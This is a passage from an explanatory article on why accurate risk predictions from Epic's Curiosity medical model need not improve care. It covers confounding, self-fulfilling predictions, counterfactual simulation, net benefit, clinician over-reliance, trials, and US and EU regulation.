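Foresight stopped because GPs control their patients' records and a national committee could object on the GPs' behalf. American doctors who work for a health system usually have no such control, because the health system holds the records and decides whether to share them. The lack of a similar dispute over Curiosity is therefore weak evidence that patients or their doctors would have agreed to the training.

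## From a risk estimate to a clinical decision

Suppose a hospital has permission to use a model, has tested it on recent local patients and trusts its risk estimates. The model estimates that a woman leaving the hospital has a 30% risk of returning within a month. The hospital still has to decide whether to act, for example by sending a nurse to her home.

Even if that percentage is right, it doesn't show that nurse visits would help the patients the model selects, or that a visit would cut this woman's own risk to 20%. A model can predict readmissions well even if nothing a nurse does prevents them. Visits can also help on average without anyone knowing how they affected a particular patient. Tests on past records, such as those published for Curiosity, measure only how well a model predicts.

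### Predictions assume care as usual

In the 1990s, American researchers trained several models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Rich Caruana, who worked on the project, described it with colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). The neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUROC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression. But a model that produced readable rules had learned the rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

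The rule matched the data because doctors knew that pneumonia is dangerous for people with asthma and usually sent them straight to intensive care. Treatment there worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The researchers chose logistic regression for use with patients because they could not see what similar rules the neural networks had learned.

Suppose that a hospital sends pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care, where 4% of them die, and that 12% would die if sent home. A model trained on the hospital's records estimates their risk of death at 4%, which is correct while the hospital keeps sending them to intensive care. If the hospital sends them home because of that estimate, their risk triples. Testing the model on held-out patients would not reveal the problem, because those patients also went to intensive care.

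Models that simulate a patient's future have the same limitation. Fan and colleagues warn that their forecasts don't describe untreated disease, because the records already reflect routine care, doctors' choice of treatment and whether patients took it. But the simulated futures include treatments, so a doctor reading them might notice that in most of those where the patient survives, the patient first has a stay in intensive care.

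For some purposes, a hospital needs a forecast under usual care. For example, a manager planning next week's beds wants to know how long patients will stay if doctors treat them as they normally do.

### Accurate predictions that do harm

A prediction can also make itself come true. Suppose a model rates 100 of a hospital's past patients as high-risk. Doctors gave 50 of them intensive treatment, and 20 of those patients died. Of the other 50, 45 died. The hospital then decides to stop giving intensive treatment to high-risk patients because their outlook is so poor.

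| | Before the decision | After the decision |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients given intensive treatment | 50 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Deaths in the high-risk group | 65 | 90 |
| Deaths in the low-risk group | 10 | 10 |
| AUROC | 0.79 | 0.90 |

The decision causes 25 more deaths, and the model's AUROC rises because the two groups' outcomes differ more. The original estimate of 65% is now too low for the high-risk group. If the developer retrains the model on the new records, it will predict 90%, which will be perfectly calibrated and will seem to justify withholding treatment.

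A helpful model can look less accurate because doctors act on its predictions. Suppose it correctly gives a group of patients a 20% risk of a heart attack, doctors prescribe a drug, and the risk falls to 10%. The predictions now look twice as high as they should be. A model retrained on these records would give similar patients a 10% risk, and doctors who treat only patients with a risk above 15% would stop prescribing the drug that kept the risk low.

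If Epic retrains Curiosity on records from hospitals that use its predictions, its researchers will need to separate changes in the patients from changes caused by the model. To do that, they would need to know which doctors saw a prediction and what they did about it. The events that Curiosity currently processes do not include this information.

### Asking what a different treatment would do

Doctors choosing a treatment need to compare what would happen to the patient under each option. Waxler and colleagues list such questions as future work, giving the example "What if metformin were initiated today?" (metformin is a diabetes drug). They hope that answering such questions will let them move from estimating risk to reducing it.

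Software could already add a metformin order to the patient's history and use Curiosity to simulate what follows. But the result would describe patients whose doctors had decided to start metformin, and these patients may differ from others in ways that affect the outcome, a problem known as confounding by indication.

Several of Epic's tests do start from a change in treatment, such as those that predict blood sugar after a patient starts a new diabetes drug. But Nagarathnam and colleagues caution that predicting events after a recorded treatment change "is not equivalent to estimating the causal effect of changing care". The episode summary for NEJM AI's *Epic’s Approach to AI with Seth Hain* (2026), a podcast interview with an Epic executive, also calls an understanding of causality essential. Epic's *A Discussion About Curiosity—and the Future of Healthcare AI* (2026) describes possible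 uses ranging from chronic disease management to diagnosis and hospital operations. Of these, chronic disease management most needs causal evidence, because it consists largely of choosing treatments.

Simulation can estimate a treatment's effect under the right conditions. For a single decision, the calculation is

E[Y<sup>a</sup>] = Σ<sub>l</sub> E[Y | L = l, A = a] × P(L = l)

Here Y<sup>a</sup> is the outcome if everyone received treatment *a*, and *L* is a patient's history before the decision. The formula averages the outcomes of patients who received *a* within each history, then weights these averages by how common each history is among all patients. For a series of decisions, simulation repeats the calculation step by step.

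Fan and colleagues list the conditions that must hold for the answer to be causal. The treatment must be clearly defined, and the record must contain everything that influenced both the doctor's choice and the outcome. Some patients with each kind of history must also have received each treatment. The pneumonia records don't meet this last condition. Hardly anyone with asthma went home, so no model could learn from those records what would have happened to such patients at home. The simulation must also be accurate for the treatments in question. If these conditions aren't met, it can reproduce doctors' past choices instead.

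### What medical world models have shown

Some researchers are building models specifically to answer what-if questions. Medical world models represent a patient's condition and how it changes over time, and the more advanced ones take treatments as a separate input that the user can alter. Fan and colleagues screened 1,455 records and found only 14 studies that met their strict definition.

In intensive care, for example, doctors give vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, to patients whose pressure is falling. A model trained on records of this care may therefore learn that vasopressors lower blood pressure, or that they do nothing. *Sign-Constrained Intervention Effects for Domain-Generalizable ICU World Models* (Xu, Konz and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that tested 81 models on patients with sepsis. Replacing the recorded drug doses with zeros, or shuffling them at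 random, hardly changed the models' errors, so the models could forecast patients' conditions without having learned what the drugs do.

Xu and colleagues supplied the missing knowledge from pharmacology as 70 rules, covering 28 drugs, for whether a drug raises or lowers a particular measurement. Their model, PhysioWorld, makes each prediction twice, once with the recorded doses and once with the doses set to zero, and takes the difference as its estimate of the drugs' effect. Vasopressors raise blood pressure, so if the model estimates that one lowers it by 6 points, it changes the effect to zero. If it estimates a rise of 4 points, it keeps the estimate.

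PhysioWorld's error was 8% to 12% lower than the best competing method's on patients or dosing practices unlike those in its training data. Reversing its pharmacological rules made it less accurate than having no rules, and rules derived from the training records gave almost no improvement, so the useful information came from outside the records. But the pharmacological rules gave only the direction of each effect, and the model still had to learn the size of the effect from the same confounded data. The researchers also measured error against what happened to patients on the doses they received, because nobody can observe how the same patient would have responded to another dose.

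A model's answer to a what-if question can depend on how many treatment settings the question changes. Intensive care staff set several ventilator controls together, so a question that changes only one may describe care that rarely occurs. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention Granularity Matters*, studied 1,019 occasions when a patient went on a ventilator. Changing only the oxygen setting moved their model's prediction by an average of 3.1%, while copying the full set of controls from a similar patient moved it by 4.9%. They note that a larger change in the prediction doesn't show that the prediction is correct. Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Patient Trajectories from the Electronic Health Records with Action-Conditioned World Models*, found that their model's predictions changed when they altered the drug sequences, but they warn against treating the differences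 as treatment effects.

In *Generating Counterfactual Patient Timelines from Real-World Data*, Akagi, Seki and colleagues (2026) in Tokyo tried a less ambitious kind of what-if simulation. They took records of people in hospital with COVID-19, changed one value at a time and ran 256 simulations per admission. When they raised creatinine, a sign of poor kidney function, simulated deaths increased and prescriptions of the antiviral remdesivir fell. Both changes match medical knowledge, and doctors were advised to use remdesivir cautiously in patients with kidney problems. But because fewer simulated patients received the drug, the extra deaths can't be attributed to kidney function alone. The researchers did not try to compare treatments, which they said would require causal modelling and better ways to check the answers.

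A model's estimate of a treatment effect can be checked in an artificial population. *Learning Continuous Patient Trajectories from Electronic Health Records (2026)* describes a test on computer-generated patients with high blood pressure, simulated once with drugs and once without. The drugs lowered blood pressure by 20.48 points, and the model's estimates were off by 0.07 to 2.07 points on average. Such a model can therefore recover a treatment effect in favourable conditions. However, the two simulated populations started out identical, whereas real patients who receive a drug usually differ from those who don't.

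Training a model on sequences of treatments and outcomes doesn't make it causal. *From Static Risk to Dynamic Trajectories (2026)* notes that forecasts from models without explicit causal assumptions reflect the care in the records and its confounding. *EHRWorld (2026)* nevertheless presents its model of patients' responses to treatment as "fully causal".

A program that searches for the best treatment adds another source of error. Suppose it compares ten treatments that all carry the same 10% risk for a patient, using 60 simulated futures for each. By chance alone, the lowest of the ten estimates will average about 4.5%, so the chosen treatment will seem to halve the risk. More simulations would reduce this effect, but the search would still favour treatments whose risk the model underestimates. Fan and colleagues describe this as a characteristic failure of planning with a learned model.

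### When an alarm is worth acting on

Hospitals can act on predictions without comparing treatments, by raising an alarm for patients above some level of risk. The right threshold depends on how much harm an unnecessary response does. A doctor who would treat at a risk of 20% or more, but not below, is in effect willing to treat four people unnecessarily for each one who needs it. Net benefit uses this trade-off to combine true and false alarms in one score:

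TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t)

*N* is the number of patients, *TP* the number of true alarms, *FP* the number of false alarms and *t* the threshold. At a threshold of 20%, *t*/(1 − *t*) is 0.25, so four false alarms cancel out one true alarm. The table compares two invented hospitals, each with 1,000 patients.

| | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 60 | 80 |
| False alarms | 90 | 320 |
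| Share of alarms that are right | 40% | 20% |
| Net benefit | 0.0375 | 0 |

The first hospital's score is 0.06 − 0.09 × 0.25 = 0.0375, which is equivalent to finding 37.5 cases per 1,000 patients with no false alarms. The second hospital finds more cases, but its false alarms cancel the benefit, so it would do equally well ignoring the model.

The second hospital's result also shows that the model was poorly calibrated there. Every patient with an alarm had a predicted risk of at least 20%, so if the predictions were accurate, more than 20% of these patients should have had the outcome, unless every prediction was exactly 20%. Stanford HAI warns that treating simulated frequencies as real risks can lead doctors to overtreat low-risk patients and miss high-risk ones. A hospital can use net benefit to measure the harm from such errors, which AUROC does not measure.

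A net benefit above zero is a low standard if doctors already recognise most of the cases. Suppose that without the model, doctors at the first hospital would have treated 50 patients correctly and 40 unnecessarily. Their net benefit would be 0.05 − 0.04 × 0.25, or 0.04, slightly higher than the model's.

The value of an alarm also depends on what it triggers. If the second hospital's alarms led only to a phone call from a nurse, doctors might accept nine unnecessary calls to reach one patient who needed help. The same 400 alarms would have a net benefit of 0.08 − 0.32/9, or about 0.044. A hospital therefore can't choose a threshold for a general model until it has decided what staff will do when a patient's risk exceeds it.

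Net benefit assumes that acting on a true alarm helps. If the first hospital's drug had no effect, the net benefit would still be 0.0375. The patients at highest risk are also not always those who benefit most from treatment. A treatment that cuts one patient's risk from 10% to 5% prevents more harm than one that cuts another's from 60% to 58%, but a list sorted by risk puts the patient at 60% first.

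### How clinicians respond

A doctor who sees a prediction can ignore it, weigh it against other evidence or follow it too readily. To test the last possibility, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose written cases of sudden breathing failure with chest X-rays (*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, 2023). Without help, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Predictions from an ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, but predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. When the biased model's predictions came with images highlighting the parts of the X-ray it had used, accuracy was still 9.1 points lower than without help.

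The experiment gives little support to the idea that doctors will reliably catch a model's errors, even with an explanation on the screen. However, the clinicians were working through test cases, and a risk percentage from coded records may influence people differently from an X-ray reading. Simulated futures could make errors harder to catch, because a detailed and medically plausible sequence of events may be persuasive even when its estimated probability is wrong.

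The opposite problem is alarm fatigue, in which staff who see many false alarms begin to dismiss correct ones too. With Epic's first sepsis model, Michigan's staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one case. A general model could make the problem worse, because adding another alarm takes so little work. Suppose a hospital sets up alarms for 20 diseases and each one wrongly flags 5% of healthy patients. If the errors are independent, 64% of healthy patients will trigger at least one alarm. Staff would have to deal with all 20 alarms, even though each might have a positive net benefit when tested alone.

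When a doctor and a model disagree, either may have the better information. Curiosity can draw on years of test results that the doctor has no time to read. The doctor can see that the patient is confused or struggling to breathe, and can read the clinical notes, which Curiosity does not process. A hospital would lose the doctor's information if it required doctors to follow the model, but if it let them override the model freely, it might gain little in cases where the model is right and they are wrong.

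Agreement between a doctor and a model can also mislead. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 20% chance of cancer and orders a scan, and the order raises the model's estimate from 5% to 20%. If the doctor treats that rise as independent evidence and adds it to the original suspicion, the doctor's estimate becomes about 54%, although nobody has learned anything new about the patient. A developer could reduce this risk by showing which recent events changed the prediction, or by calculating it without the doctor's latest orders.

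### Trials that measure what happens to patients

To find out whether predictions improve care, researchers have to compare patients whose doctors receive the predictions with similar patients whose doctors don't. The studies of Curiosity, RAVEN, MOTOR and ETHOS instead compared predictions with past records, so they don't show whether care got better or worse. Nagarathnam and colleagues acknowledge that Curiosity's eventual impact depends on showing that its applications improve care.

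Trials of simpler tools show why accuracy isn't enough. In *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, F. Perry Wilson and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 6,030 patients at six American hospitals to care with or without an alert. The alerts used a standard definition of kidney injury based on blood tests, so they identified existing injuries instead of predicting new ones. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients in the alert group and 20.9% of the others had a worsening kidney injury, needed dialysis or died. At the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients died with alerts and 8.6% without. This difference is based on only 765 patients and may be due to chance, but the trial gives no reason to assume that alerting doctors to a problem is harmless.

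A more encouraging trial gave doctors a clear way to act on the prediction. Christopher Manz and colleagues (2020) tested a model that estimated cancer patients' risk of dying within six months. Oncologists received weekly emails that listed high-risk patients and compared their performance with their colleagues', followed by text reminders. They discussed patients' goals and wishes at 15.2% of appointments with high-risk patients, up from 3.6%. The trial tested the predictions, emails and reminders together, so it can't show how much the predictions contributed.

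Curiosity's new predictions of death might be useful in the same way. Nagarathnam and colleagues mention earlier uses of mortality scores to decide which patients to approach about home-based care and end-of-life wishes. A doctor can have this conversation without knowing what any treatment would do, and if the prediction is wrong, the conversation does less harm than an unnecessary drug. But if staff treat a high score as a reason to give up on a patient, the prediction could become self-fulfilling.

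### One model with many intended uses

Regulators could require evidence before a hospital uses a model, but under device law they generally assess a product for a particular purpose. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges a product's intended use mainly from its maker's labels, advertising and other statements. If Epic offers Curiosity's forecasts of length of stay for planning beds, the software is administrative and is not legally a medical device, but it may be one if Epic offers the same simulated futures to help doctors decide who needs intensive care.

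A 2016 US law, the 21st Century Cures Act, excludes some software that supports clinical decisions from its definition of a medical device. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings, and it must work with medical information of the kind found in a patient's record. It must support recommendations to health professionals, not patients, and those professionals must be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

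The FDA's 2022 guidance generally treated software that gives the probability of a specific disease as a device. In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its guidance on software that gives a doctor a single recommendation. It doesn't intend to enforce device requirements if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other conditions. Software for urgent decisions is still more likely to count as a device, because doctors may not have time to review the basis for its recommendations.

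Independent review is the hardest condition for Curiosity to meet. Epic can describe the training data and publish accuracy scores, but a doctor can't tell from these, or from the simulated futures, why Curiosity estimates a particular patient's risk at 30%. The exemption is therefore easier to justify for a simple risk score, whose few inputs a doctor can check, than for a model with 4.3 billion parameters.

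The larger difficulty is that Curiosity has no single intended use. A regulator could assess it for predicting readmission in adults, with a stated threshold and response, but a hospital could then search the same simulated futures for pancreatic cancer. Device law mainly covers companies that make and sell products, and doctors have wide freedom to use those products for other purposes. Epic could limit clinical users to a list of approved questions, each with its own tests. That would be safer, but it would bring back much of the outcome-by-outcome work that a general model was supposed to avoid.

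American rules on health record software instead require disclosure. Since January 2025, vendors with federally certified software have had to give users information about the predictive tools they supply, including intended uses, uses to avoid, training data and measures of accuracy and fairness. The required information also includes external validation and studies of the tool's effect on patients, but a vendor can report that it has none. The rules would help a hospital notice missing evidence without obliging Epic to produce it. In December 2025, the US health department proposed removing these disclosure requirements, so they may no longer apply when Epic releases Curiosity in 2027. Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts.

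The European Union's AI Act imposes more duties, but most of the relevant ones don't yet apply. Under EU device law, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment usually needs an assessment by an outside body, which also makes it high-risk under the AI Act. Its maker must manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep records and design the software so that people can oversee it. The Act mentions the danger that people will rely too much on a system's output.

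An amendment agreed in May 2026 postponed these duties by a year for AI in medical devices, to 2 August 2028. For uses that the Act lists separately, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency, they will apply from 2 December 2027. The European Commission has separately proposed a reform of device law under which most of the high-risk duties would no longer apply directly to medical devices. Existing device law applies in the meantime.

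The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, but Curiosity would probably not qualify as one. The criteria in the Commission's guidance are that a model generates language, images or video and took more than 10<sup>23</sup> calculations to train. Curiosity-0826-4B generates medical codes and took about 3.1 × 10<sup>22</sup>. If Epic offered it in the EU, its legal status would therefore depend mainly on the purposes Epic stated for it. A hospital that gave the model a new, high-risk purpose could become the provider under the Act and take on the duties that would otherwise be Epic's.
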